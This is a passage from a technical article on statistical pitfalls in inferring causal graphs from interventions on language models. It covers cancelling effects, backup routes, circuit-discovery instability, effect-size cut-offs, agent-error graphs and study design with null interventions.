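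An equivalence test does not detect effects that cancel. If 500 of 5,000 answers change from right to wrong and another 500 change from wrong to right, the 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −1.0 to +1.0 points. With a 2-point margin, the effect would be classed as negligible. This is correct for average accuracy, but it would be wrong to conclude that the chain of thought doesn't affect the answer.

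Bao and colleagues' tables report only net accuracy, but they show signs of such offsetting changes. On addition, a wrong hint lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-70B from 45.8% to 42.2%, a net loss of 18 answers out of 500. The table marks this loss as non-significant at the 0.01 level, which is possible only if at least 44 answers changed between right and wrong, including at least 13 that went from wrong to right. Because the result is non-significant, the later rule of Fu and colleagues omits the arrow from instruction to answer and labels the model a "causal chain".

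A larger case comes from the same model and task, with a correct chain of thought held fixed. Asking the model to play a different role raised its accuracy from 33.2% to 38.6%, which the table also marks as non-significant. If that mark is correct, more than 100 of the 500 answers must have changed. Both inferences depend on the table's significance marks, and the paper omits at least one such mark elsewhere.

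A wrong hint can correct some arithmetic answers because the researchers made these hints by replacing one digit of the correct answer. Such a hint contains useful information for a model that often gets several digits wrong. This could also explain why wrong hints raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiplication when the prompt included worked examples.

The remedy is to compare the answers themselves as well as their correctness. A single changed answer proves an effect only if the model is fully deterministic. Commercial models can give slightly different output even at temperature 0, so the researcher also needs to run each unedited prompt twice and count how many answers change.

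McNemar's test works for this comparison too. Each question gets two yes-or-no results, one for whether the answer changed after the edit and one for whether it changed in the plain rerun. Suppose that, of 500 answers, 95 changed only after the edit, 10 only in the rerun, and five in both. The large-sample statistic is 85²/105, or about 69, far above the cut-off of 6.63. Testing correctness on the same data could easily give a statistic near zero.

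When the hint is wrong, counting the answers that switch to the hinted value is an even more specific measure. A model is very unlikely to produce a particular wrong seven-digit number by chance, so a few such switches would be strong evidence that the hint affected the answer.

### Two routes to the same answer

An effect can also stay hidden because something else would have produced the same answer. For example, a model might be able to get the sum of two numbers either by adding them internally or by reading it off its written steps.

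| Internal calculation | Written steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Right |
| Intact | Corrupted | Right |
| Disrupted | Intact | Right |
| Disrupted | Corrupted | Wrong |

A researcher who starts from the first row and disturbs one route at a time finds that neither change has an effect. The graph would have no arrows, although the answer depends on both routes. A larger sample would not help, because the true effect of each single change is zero.

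GPT-4 probably has at least one internal route to the answer on six-digit addition that bypasses the steps it writes. Bao and colleagues report that it gets 99.6% of the sums right without writing steps and 99.8% with them. In 74.4% of cases, it writes faulty steps and still gives the right answer. Corrupting the steps lowers its accuracy only from 100% to 99.4%, so the graph has no arrow from chain of thought to answer. The internal route is clearly enough on its own, but this experiment cannot show whether the written steps would be enough without it.

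Another result in the same table gives some indirect evidence that the arrow should be missing. A wrong hint lowered GPT-4's accuracy on addition by 17.4 points when the prompt contained its own, mostly faulty steps, and by 15.4 points when the prompt contained fully correct steps. If the written steps were a working backup, correct steps should have protected the model much better. GPT-4 seems to have mostly ignored its steps on this task.

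A direct test would disturb the internal route by replacing the numbers in the question while keeping the written steps that were correct for the original numbers. If the model still gives the original sum, the written steps can determine the answer.

This fits the definition of a direct cause in Zhang and Spirtes's 2008 paper. One variable directly causes another if changing the first makes a difference to the second under at least one setting of all the remaining variables. An experiment that tests only the usual setting can therefore show that an arrow exists, but not that it is absent.

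### Components that compensate for each other

Components of language models can also stand in for each other. A standard way to test what a component does is to remove it, or replace its output with an average, and measure how the model's output changes. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer, a later layer often compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in several families of models when they removed single attention heads. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between texts and sometimes more than made up for the lost effect.

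Suppose an attention head adds 2 units to the model's internal score for the correct next word. When researchers remove the head, later components add 1.6 units more than before, so the score falls by only 0.4. A test based on that fall may leave the head's edge out of the graph. The 0.4 is the correct total effect of removing the head, but the head's direct contribution was five times as large.

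The researcher can measure the direct contribution by holding the later components at the outputs they had before the removal, so that they can't compensate for it. This resembles testing difficulty against score with thinking held fixed.

Removing several components together can reveal backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Grouping the heads makes the search manageable. In Richard Zhe Wang's map of that model, holding the outputs of a group of 30 heads constant damaged copying much more than doing so for only the five known induction heads in the group, so other heads in the group evidently support copying too. The experiment does not show whether those other heads always contribute or only take over when the five fail.

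### Testing a reasoning step in two contexts

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of a second context to single steps in a chain of thought in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. They ask whether each step, including an "aha moment" where the model starts to check its own solution, affects the answer or only looks like reasoning.

The researchers first record the model's answer after its full chain of thought. They then cut the chain off right after the step in question, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability that the model assigns to the recorded answer. They do this with the original step and with a version with slightly changed numbers. They run this comparison in two contexts, once with all earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well.

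Here is an invented example for one step:

| Earlier steps | Probability with original step | Probability with altered step | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98% | 97% | 0.01 |
| Altered | 60% | 15% | 0.45 |

The step looks useless when the context is intact, because the earlier steps already lead to the answer, but it makes a large difference when the context is altered. The "True-Thinking Score" is the average of the absolute values of the two effects, which is 0.23 here. Using absolute values keeps a helpful effect in one context from cancelling a harmful one in the other.

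Many steps score close to zero in both contexts. The paper counts a step as "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps are decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average score on harder competition problems was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Influential and decorative steps alternate within the same chain, and some self-checks are decorative.

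The scores do predict results outside the test that produced them. The model kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps and gave it the rest, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps. When they trained a model on chains shortened in this way, its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while the average length of its reasoning fell from 732 to 488 tokens. This is a reduction of one third, although the paper reports it as 66%.

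A low score is weaker evidence that a step is unimportant when the step comes early. Near the beginning of a long solution, the model may give the recorded answer a probability of 2% whether or not a step is correct, because most of the work is still to come. The step then scores near zero even if everything after it depends on it. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues find that later steps score higher on average. The deletion experiment does not fully settle whether low-scoring steps matter, because the remaining later steps already contain the results of the deleted ones. The model may need a step to write the rest of the solution, even if it can get the answer from the finished later steps without it.

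Testing a step in only two contexts, with the earlier steps all intact or all altered, can also miss an effect. Suppose the model follows the majority of three steps that each state a result. Altering the third step changes nothing if the two earlier steps are both intact or both altered. The third step matters only when exactly one of the others is intact, a context the experiment never creates. With 20 earlier steps, there are about a million combinations of intact and altered steps. A researcher could test a random selection of them, which would catch many of these cases but would require more runs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal routes and do not present it as a way to recover the complete causal graph.

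## Thresholds on effect size instead of significance

A researcher could drop the p-value and draw an edge whenever the measured effect reaches a chosen size. For a wrong hint, the rule might be a change in accuracy of at least 2 percentage points. The graph is then meant to contain a fixed set of edges, those whose true effects are at least that large. With a significance test, adding questions makes weaker effects detectable, so the set changes with the number of questions.

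The researcher still has only an estimate of each effect. This table gives our calculation of how often the 2-point rule draws an edge if 4% of answers change in total.

| True drop in accuracy | 204 questions | 600 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 point | 20% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 points | About half | About half | About half |
| 3 points | 71% | 91% | Over 99.9% |

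With 10,000 questions, the rule works well unless the effect is close to the cut-off. It leaves out the 1-point effect, for which McNemar's test at α = 0.01 would draw an edge about 99% of the time. With 204 questions, the rule draws an edge for a non-existent effect 11% of the time, far more often than McNemar's test would. If the true effect equals the cut-off, the rule draws an edge about half the time at any sample size.

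### How circuit discovery works

Researchers who look for circuits inside language models usually select edges by effect size and rarely by p-value. Shi and colleagues apply their tests after a circuit has been found, to check whether it performs its function.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes a typical task in which the model must make a verb agree with its subject. "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb and "The books on the table" for a plural one. To score an edge, the researcher runs the model on the first text, replaces the signal on that edge with the signal from the second text, and measures how far the output shifts towards plural verbs. The researcher averages each edge's score over many such pairs and keeps the edges whose averages are furthest from zero.

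Exact scoring is slow. The smallest GPT-2 has 32,491 edges if each attention head's three inputs count separately, so scoring them all on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs. Most researchers therefore estimate the scores from gradients, which show how the output would respond to a tiny change in each signal. This method is called edge attribution patching (EAP). A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between the two texts.

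### Circuits from resampled data

The researcher wants an edge's average score over all prompts of a given kind, but has only a sample of them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much scores vary across prompts. In the smallest GPT-2, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score was typically about half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

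Averaging over many prompts removes most of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. An error of that size can still change which edges end up in the circuit, because the circuit includes only a few of thousands of edges, and many of them probably have scores close to the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples by picking prompts at random, with replacement, from the original dataset, and ran the whole procedure on each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their edges. Circuits in the two Llama models, which have about a billion parameters each, were less stable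 than those in GPT-2.

Freshly generated and paraphrased prompts gave more stable circuits, with average overlaps of 0.790 and 0.799. This is odd, since two fresh samples should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size. Something else in the set-up may also differ, so 0.561 is better read as a warning than as a typical value.

The researchers also changed settings such as the scoring method while keeping the data fixed. One task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a ring to" with the name that appears only once. In one Llama model, changing the settings reduced the overlap with a representative circuit to 0.071. But the circuits in that comparison had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about circuits that work well. Circuits can also be stable but inaccurate.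 On verb agreement, the same model's circuits were much more stable but disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of prompts.

### Better scores and more data

Wu and colleagues reduce the instability by improving the scores with a method called CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by the average gradient. CEAP multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step and adds up the results. Suppose a signal rises by 9 in the first step, when the gradient is 1, and by 1 in the second, when the gradient is 0. The output then changes by 9, which is the score CEAP gives, while EAP-IG gives 10 × 0.5 = 5.

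To compare CEAP with EAP-IG, researchers took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a collection of about 10,000, used each method to find a circuit from each sample, and calculated the overlap between all six pairs of each method's circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, reports that circuits became steadily more stable as the dataset grew. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to formally guarantee that a circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset.

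An average can hide an edge that matters on only some prompts, and neither remedy fixes this. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 uses different circuits for different sentence patterns. On verb agreement, the patterns fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Suppose an edge has an effect of 1.0 on half the prompts and none on the rest. Its average effect is 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.6 would exclude it, although half the answers depend on it. If the researcher had included enough additional prompts of the first kind, the edge would be in the graph.

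### Defensible choices, different circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied how much a circuit depends on choices that two competent researchers could make differently. Using the smallest GPT-2 and the task with names, Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score edges, what signal to put in place of a disabled edge, how to measure the circuit's performance, and how strict a cut-off to apply. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the cut-off.

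EU law requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work, and Mahale asks whether a circuit could serve as evidence. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers of the model contribute most and how many components are involved. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) named the early layers, and the second most common (28%) named the late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

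Differences in size explain much of this. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and 60% of them were at one of these two extremes. A circuit with 10 edges can overlap by at most 0.1% with one that has 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all 10. About 18% of all pairs combine these two sizes. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random sets of edges.

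How the researcher disabled edges and which altered text supplied the replacement signals together explained 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale). An effect on accuracy has a unit that people understand, but an edge's effect inside a network has no natural scale, so the same cut-off can be strict under one method and lenient under another. More data would not fix this, since using the same random sample of prompts throughout reduced the disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points, while using the same performance measure reduced it by 14.

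According to Mahale, the results do not show that circuits are no better than random ones, or that random seeds cause the instability. They also do not support conclusions about larger models, because the study covers one model and one task. Mahale also does not think the circuits are a single mechanism described in different ways. Two circuits agreed hardly more often than chance about which prompts they got right, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

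### When different circuits do the same job

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) come close to the opposite view. They gave a copying task to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They used common words in some datasets and rare words in others to see whether the model handles them with different circuits. Across the five models, with five kinds of dataset and three samples of each, they found 75 circuits.

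The ACDC algorithm applies an effect-size cut-off directly. It goes through the edges and deletes each one whose removal changes the model's output probabilities by less than a set amount. When the search was repeated with a new sample of the same kind, the two resulting graphs had an average overlap of 0.80 for the smallest model and 0.39 for the largest. Switching to words of a different frequency lowered the overlap by only another 0.01 to 0.03.

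The circuits differed in some of their edges but performed similarly. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared across most kinds of dataset recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Edges found for only one kind of dataset rarely reappeared in a new sample. When the researchers added these edges to the shared ones, performance improved almost as much on the other kinds of dataset as on the kind the edges came from. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

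Backup connections can produce this result. If either of two edges is enough, ACDC can delete whichever it tests first, which makes the other essential. The graph then contains only one of them, although both have the same role in the model. A different sample or a slightly different cut-off could reverse the choice.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method and one cut-off for each model, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. Circuits with 51% accuracy are close to guessing between two names, so they can't be expected to get the same prompts right. But agreement was also near chance among Mahale's more accurate circuits, so guessing does not explain the whole conflict.

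### Keeping the edges that recur

If a single run is unreliable, a researcher can do many and keep the edges that appear most often. Statisticians know this as stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, introduced. The researcher draws many random subsamples, usually half the data each, runs the selection method on each one, and keeps the variables that it selects in at least a share π of the runs. The expected number of false selections then satisfies

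false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

where p is the number of candidates and q the average number selected per run. With 1,000 possible edges, 20 selected per run and π = 0.9, the bound is 0.5 false edges. With π = 0.6, it is 2.

The bound requires the selection method to do at least as well as random guessing. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that, in practice, the bound also assumes every irrelevant variable has the same chance of selection. This seems unlikely inside a neural network, where some components send much stronger signals than others. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) presents a later version of the method that instead limits how many variables with a low selection probability end up in the final set.

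*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies the idea to circuits but varies the cut-offs instead of the data. It takes one graph of a model's internal features for a single prompt and prunes it separately with several combinations of node and edge cut-offs. An edge's stability is the share of pruned graphs that contain it. Edges in every pruned graph form the "core", other edges in at least half are "contingent", and the rest are "noise".

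Parekh pairs strict cut-offs for nodes with lenient ones for edges, and vice versa. If both cut-offs became stricter together, each pruned graph would contain the next, and the core would just be the smallest graph.

With nine combinations, the core was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least once. It kept 81% of the total edge strength in Gemma-2-2B and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh also copied the activations of the core's nodes from one prompt to another to test whether the model's answer would change to match. Copying the core's nodes shifted the answer 57% as far as copying all the surviving nodes did, while copying random nodes shifted it 20% as far.

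But the result depends on which cut-offs the researcher includes. With nine combinations, the core kept more edge strength than the same number of randomly chosen surviving edges on 37 of 50 Gemma prompts. With five combinations, it did so on only 20.

Parekh notes that CIRCUS has no guarantee about false discoveries. It also can't detect sampling error, because every pruned graph uses the same scores from the same prompt. If an error makes an edge look too strong, it does so in all nine graphs, and the edge may end up in the core. An edge that passes four of the nine combinations counts as noise, although it may be real but weaker than the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping edges that appear in most searches on new samples, which is closer to the original idea.

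### A graph of agent errors

Effect-size cut-offs also appear in graphs of what AI systems do. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) draws a causal graph of the errors that AI agents make during long tasks. Each node is a type of error, and an arrow means that one error makes another more likely. For example, a formatting error may cause the agent to lose track of information later. The data come from two collections of annotated failures, TRAIL (148 records, 19 types of error) and MAST (393 records, 13 types).

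Hou and colleagues begin with an observational screen. An arrow from error A to error B has to meet three conditions:

- A comes first in at least 55% of the records that contain both errors at different steps.
- B is at least 5 percentage points more common in records with A than in records without it.
- At least three records contain both errors.

This leaves 27 possible arrows for TRAIL and 43 for MAST. A search for the graph that best balances fit and simplicity reduces these to 13 and 23.

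The researchers then test each remaining arrow with an intervention. A language model removes error A by rewriting the step that contains it, and the agent continues from there with its tools' original outputs. A language model checks that the repair worked and judges whether B still occurs. MAST's records cannot be rerun, so a language model simulates how the conversation would have continued.

The effect is a risk difference, the share of cases with B before the repair minus the share after it. Since every selected record contains B, the effect equals the share of reruns in which B disappears. An arrow passes if its effect is above 0.15 and it has at least one verified rerun.

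| | TRAIL | MAST |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows tested | 13 | 23 |
| Verified reruns in total | 308 | 396 |
| Reruns per arrow: fewest, median, most | 1, 16, 73 | 0, 8, 81 |
| Arrows that passed | 12 | 11 |

A cut-off of 0.15 means little with so few reruns. With one rerun, the measured effect is either 0 or 1. With eight reruns, the median for MAST, an arrow fails if B disappears once and passes if B disappears twice. Two disappearances in eight reruns give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of 3% to 65%.

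The comparison also lacks a control, because the rule compares each repaired rerun with the original record instead of an unrepaired rerun. Agents don't behave identically every time, so B might sometimes disappear even without a repair. If B disappeared from a fifth of unrepaired reruns, an arrow with no real effect would pass about 65% of the time with 16 reruns and nearly 90% of the time with 73. More data would make this false edge more likely because the measured effect would approach 0.20, which is above the cut-off. In TRAIL, B disappeared in 57.5% of the trials overall, so it is not surprising that nearly every arrow passed.

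Missing arrows are just as hard to interpret. At least one of MAST's 23 candidates had no verified rerun, so it failed without being tested. In about 70% of the MAST trials that Hou and colleagues summarise, the simulated conversation did not show whether B would have occurred. These trials give no evidence for or against an arrow, but they pull the average towards zero and can keep it below the cut-off.

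Many real connections may be missing because too few records contain both errors, so Hou and colleagues add back arrows with a strong correlation when they use the graph to help a language model find errors. The strength of a correlation is the geometric mean of two numbers from the screen, which are how often A comes first and how much more common B is when A occurs. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the strength is 0.4, which meets TRAIL's cut-off of 0.35 but not MAST's 0.50. The enlarged graphs have 19 and 25 arrows, of which the interventions support 12 and 11 respectively. An arrow that failed its intervention test can return this way. The researchers use only the arrows that passed when they explain failures and decide what to repair.

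The enlarged graph helps with detection, but this is weak evidence that its arrows are right. On one part of TRAIL, Hou and colleagues compared it with a graph of 12 random arrows between types of error that had failed the screen. Detection was better with the enlarged graph for four of five open models, but that graph had seven more arrows. The 12 arrows that had passed the intervention test beat the random ones for only two of the five models.

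### What the cut-off changes

An effect-size cut-off keeps trivial effects out of the graph once there is enough data to measure them well. For example, if a wrong hint lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, its measured effect on 10,000 questions will almost never reach a 2-point cut-off. A larger sample also brings the graph closer to a fixed target, the graph of all effects whose true size exceeds the cut-off, provided that the researcher measures the right effect against a proper control.

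Noise still determines whether edges close to an effect-size threshold are included, and a missing edge is no better evidence of no effect than it is with a significance test. If B disappears in one of eight reruns, the edge to B misses the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of disappearance runs from 0.3% to 53%.

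## Designing and checking a study that infers a causal graph

A researcher can prevent many of these errors by making the main decisions before the experiment, and can measure others by testing the method on cases with a known answer. The example below uses invented results for the graph of instruction, chain of thought and answer in one model that multiplies three-digit numbers. A program can generate as many of these multiplication questions as the study needs.

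### Decisions before the experiment

The plan names the two possible arrows and two interventions for each. For the arrow from chain of thought to answer, these are a corrupted and a correct chain of thought. For the arrow from instruction to answer, they are a wrong hint and a different role. The plan also sets the margin, here 2 percentage points of accuracy, and a rule for applying the three verdicts described earlier to two interventions per arrow:

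- An arrow is an edge if at least one of its interventions has a significant effect at α = 0.005, unless an equivalence test puts that effect within the margin. Two tests at this level keep the chance of a false edge at or below 1%.
- An arrow is negligible if equivalence tests put both effects within the margin.
- Any other arrow is undecided.

A pilot on separate questions helps the researcher choose edits that work. Reusing the pilot questions in the main analysis would exaggerate the effects of the chosen edits. For example, if five edits each truly lower accuracy by 2 points and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the largest estimate averages about 3.2 points.

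The pilot also shows how many answers change between right and wrong, which the sample size depends on. Suppose it is 5%. For 90% power, each equivalence test then needs about 1,350 questions and each test for a 2-point effect about 2,080. A somewhat larger sample avoids undecided results altogether:

n ≥ s × (z + 1.645)² / δ²

Here s is the share of answers that change, δ is the margin, and z is 2.81 for α = 0.005. The formula gives about 2,480 questions, so the study uses 2,500. At this size, any estimate is either far enough from zero to be significant or close enough to pass the equivalence test.

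### A model results table

The model gets 84% of the 2,500 questions right without any intervention. The last two rows show null interventions, which should have no effect.

| Intervention | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change (points) | 90% interval | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted chain of thought | 520 | 20 | −20.0 | −21.4 to −18.6 | < 0.001 | Edge |
| Correct chain of thought | 15 | 290 | +11.0 | +9.9 to +12.1 | < 0.001 | Edge |
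| Wrong hint | 48 | 38 | −0.4 | −1.0 to +0.2 | 0.28 | Negligible |
| Different role | 115 | 80 | −1.4 | −2.3 to −0.5 | 0.012 | Undecided |
| Plain rerun | 12 | 14 | +0.1 | −0.3 to +0.4 | 0.69 | Negligible |
| Neutral sentence instead of the hint | 40 | 37 | −0.1 | −0.7 to +0.5 | 0.73 | Negligible |

The graph has a solid arrow from chain of thought to answer, which marks an edge. The arrow from instruction to answer is dashed, meaning undecided, because the role change might lower accuracy by more than 2 points. The model is fully connected if this second edge exists and a causal chain if it doesn't.

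The result for the role change was undecided because the change altered 7.8% of answers, more than expected from the pilot. Avoiding an undecided result would have taken about 3,870 questions. The researcher could run more questions, but adding them until a test becomes significant raises the risk of a false edge. It is safer to write the rule for extending the study into the plan.

### The probability of each graph

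The researcher can report the probability of each graph instead of a single label. For this purpose, an arrow belongs in the graph if the true effect of at least one of its interventions exceeds the margin.

A bootstrap gives an approximate probability for each graph. The researcher resamples whole questions, recalculates the four effects and records the resulting graph. Over several thousand repetitions, about 86% of the recorded graphs would be the causal chain, 14% would be fully connected and almost none would be either of the other two.

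Rerunning the significance tests in each resample would instead show roughly how often a repeat of the study would find an effect significant. The role change would be significant in about 38% of resamples. With 25,000 questions and the same proportions, it would be significant in nearly every resample, although the estimated effect would still be only 1.4 points. The share of resamples with an effect beyond the margin would fall to almost zero.

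The bootstrap is unreliable when very few answers change. If a hint changes none of 204 answers, it changes none in any resample, so the bootstrap estimates zero uncertainty. A Bayesian model that initially treats every possible rate as equally likely implies only that the hint probably changes fewer than 1.5% of answers.

A Bayesian model can also combine results from different tasks. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends hierarchical models when some tasks have far fewer questions than others. These models treat the tasks as related and pull uncertain estimates towards the average. Suppose a small task shows a drop of 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.5, while the average drop across tasks is 0.5 points and true effects vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 1 point. The combined estimate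 for the small task is a drop of 1.1 points, and the probability that the true drop exceeds 2 points falls from 63% to 14%.

This adjustment depends on the assumption that the tasks are alike. In Bao and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5, a wrong hint lowered accuracy by 55.4 points on addition and by less than 5 points on every other task. The standard deviation of the effects across the six tasks is about 22 points, so a model that pooled all six would hardly adjust the estimate for FOLIO. Pooling only the three logic tasks would adjust it more, but three tasks are too few to estimate how much the true effects vary.

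A claim about tasks in general also requires testing many tasks, even if the model repeats each one many times. In an example from *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each. The standard error is 2.5 points if the 400 attempts are treated as independent, but 7.3 points after accounting for their grouping into 20 tasks.

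### Simulating the study

Before the experiment, the researcher can simulate the whole procedure to measure its error rates. A program chooses the true effects, generates changed answers at rates that match those effects, and applies the rule from the plan. Repeating this many times shows how often each verdict is wrong.

The simulated effects should be as small as real ones often are, because almost any procedure would look reliable in a simulation that used only 20-point effects. Of the 12 wrong-hint effects that Fu and colleagues report for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, ten are smaller than 2 points.

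For one intervention that changes 5% of answers, the normal approximation gives these chances of each verdict:

| True drop | Edge, 500 questions | Negligible, 500 | Undecided, 500 | Edge, 2,500 questions | Negligible, 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 28% | 72% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 1 point | 4% | 17% | 79% | 28% | 72% |
| 2 points | 21% | 4% | 75% | 95% | 5% |
| 3 points | 58% | 0.4% | 42% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

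With 500 questions, the size of the arithmetic tasks in both studies of reasoning, the verdict on effects of up to 2 points is usually "undecided", which is inconvenient but accurate. With 2,500 questions, undecided results disappear, and the difficult cases are effects between zero and the margin, such as a 1-point drop, which gets an arrow 28% of the time.

A simulation can reveal a programming mistake or a sample that is too small, but not whether the edits to the model's text do what the researcher intends.

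### Null interventions

Null interventions measure how much the answers vary without the hint, either when the same prompt is rerun or when a neutral sentence that should not matter replaces the hint. In the results table, the hint moved 86 answers between right and wrong and the neutral sentence moved 77, so most of the changes under the hint may come from adding any sentence.

Bao and colleagues' tables seem to include accidental reruns. GPT-3.5's accuracy with a correct chain of thought appears twice, once as the result of an intervention and once as the baseline for another experiment. The two figures are 63.8% and 64.2% on multiplication, and 77.7% and 78.2% on ProofWriter, so results at temperature 0 seem to vary by about half a percentage point between runs.

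Their baseline step also works as a null intervention. GPT-3.5 gained 10.8 points on addition at this step, a net gain of 54 right answers. It started with 163 wrong answers, so at most 163 answers can have changed from wrong to right and 109 from right to wrong, or 272 in total. The McNemar statistic is therefore at least 54²/272, or 10.7, which is well above the cut-off of 6.63, so the test would have added an arrow to the graph for a step that should have changed nothing.

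One or two null interventions can reveal a large problem like this one but cannot confirm a low error rate. If 20 independent null tests produce no false edges, the actual rate of false edges could still be as high as 14% (the one-sided 95% upper bound). Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 such tests without a false edge, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Plain reruns across many tasks and models are the easiest way to get that many tests.

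### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can test circuit-finding methods on networks built to work in a known way. Tracr, a 2023 tool, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known from the program. But most of these weights are zero, which makes the network very different from a trained model.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to follow the same kinds of programs. During training, they replaced an internal value in both the program and the network with its value from another input, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed. They also replaced values in parts of the network that had no counterpart in the program, and penalised any change in the output. The right answer for these null interventions is known to be no effect, so an edge through such a part is false. For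 the 16 main networks in the collection of 86, training continued until replacing values in these extra parts never changed the output on validation data.

The guarantee applies when a method replaces signals with values from other inputs. An extra part can still add a constant to the output, so a method that replaces signals with zeros may find that the part has an effect.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on the 16 main networks, which have an average of 3.3 edges each. Two were EAP and EAP-IG, the gradient-based methods described earlier. The third was the paper's own method, CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activity from that of earlier components and sets weak links to zero. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

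| Method | False edges per network | Missing edges per network | Drawn edges that are false | Real edges that are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 44% | 67% |
| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 1.65 | 25% | 50% |
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 24% | 57% |

All three methods miss at least half of the real edges, so an edge's absence from one of these circuits is weak evidence that the edge doesn't exist. The averages could be quite different on another set of networks, because two of the 16 networks account for more than half of each method's false edges.

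These error rates may not carry over to ordinary language models, a concern that Bayat Makou and colleagues also mention. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds more InterpBench-style networks but reports that there appears to be no established way to find a provably correct circuit in an ordinary transformer.

When researchers don't know the true circuit, they usually score a proposed one by replacing all signals outside it and measuring how well it reproduces the model's output. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two circuits of the same size gets the higher score. They defined the better circuit as the one that gave the full model's answer more often on new prompts. Among circuits that four discovery methods found in ordinary language models, the worse circuit scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs.

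Some replacement signals can make the score much more likely to rank the worse of two circuits higher. For one task, in which the model compares years, Geng and colleagues made their own circuits by swapping components in and out of a published one. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53% when they were zeros. They attribute this to the circuit's own components receiving unfamiliar inputs once everything around them has changed. They always judged which circuit was worse using replacement signals from other prompts, which may favour scores that use the same kind. Even so, the score needs to be tested before researchers use it to evaluate a circuit.

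Chains of thought have no equally general set of known cases. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two partial substitutes, both tied to particular tasks. Experts can label reasoning as faithful or unfaithful, or researchers can design tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have computed.

### Comparing a graph with random guessing

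A method can score well on known cases and still do no better than chance. Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, gives an example with five variables, which allow ten possible edges, of which eight are real. An estimated graph has seven edges, six of them real, so its precision (the share of drawn edges that are real) is 0.86 and its recall (the share of real edges that it includes) is 0.75. The seven edges were guessed at random, and these respectable-looking scores are the medians for random graphs of that size.

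If an estimate places its edges at random, its average scores ignoring direction are

precision = real edges / possible edges

recall = drawn edges / possible edges

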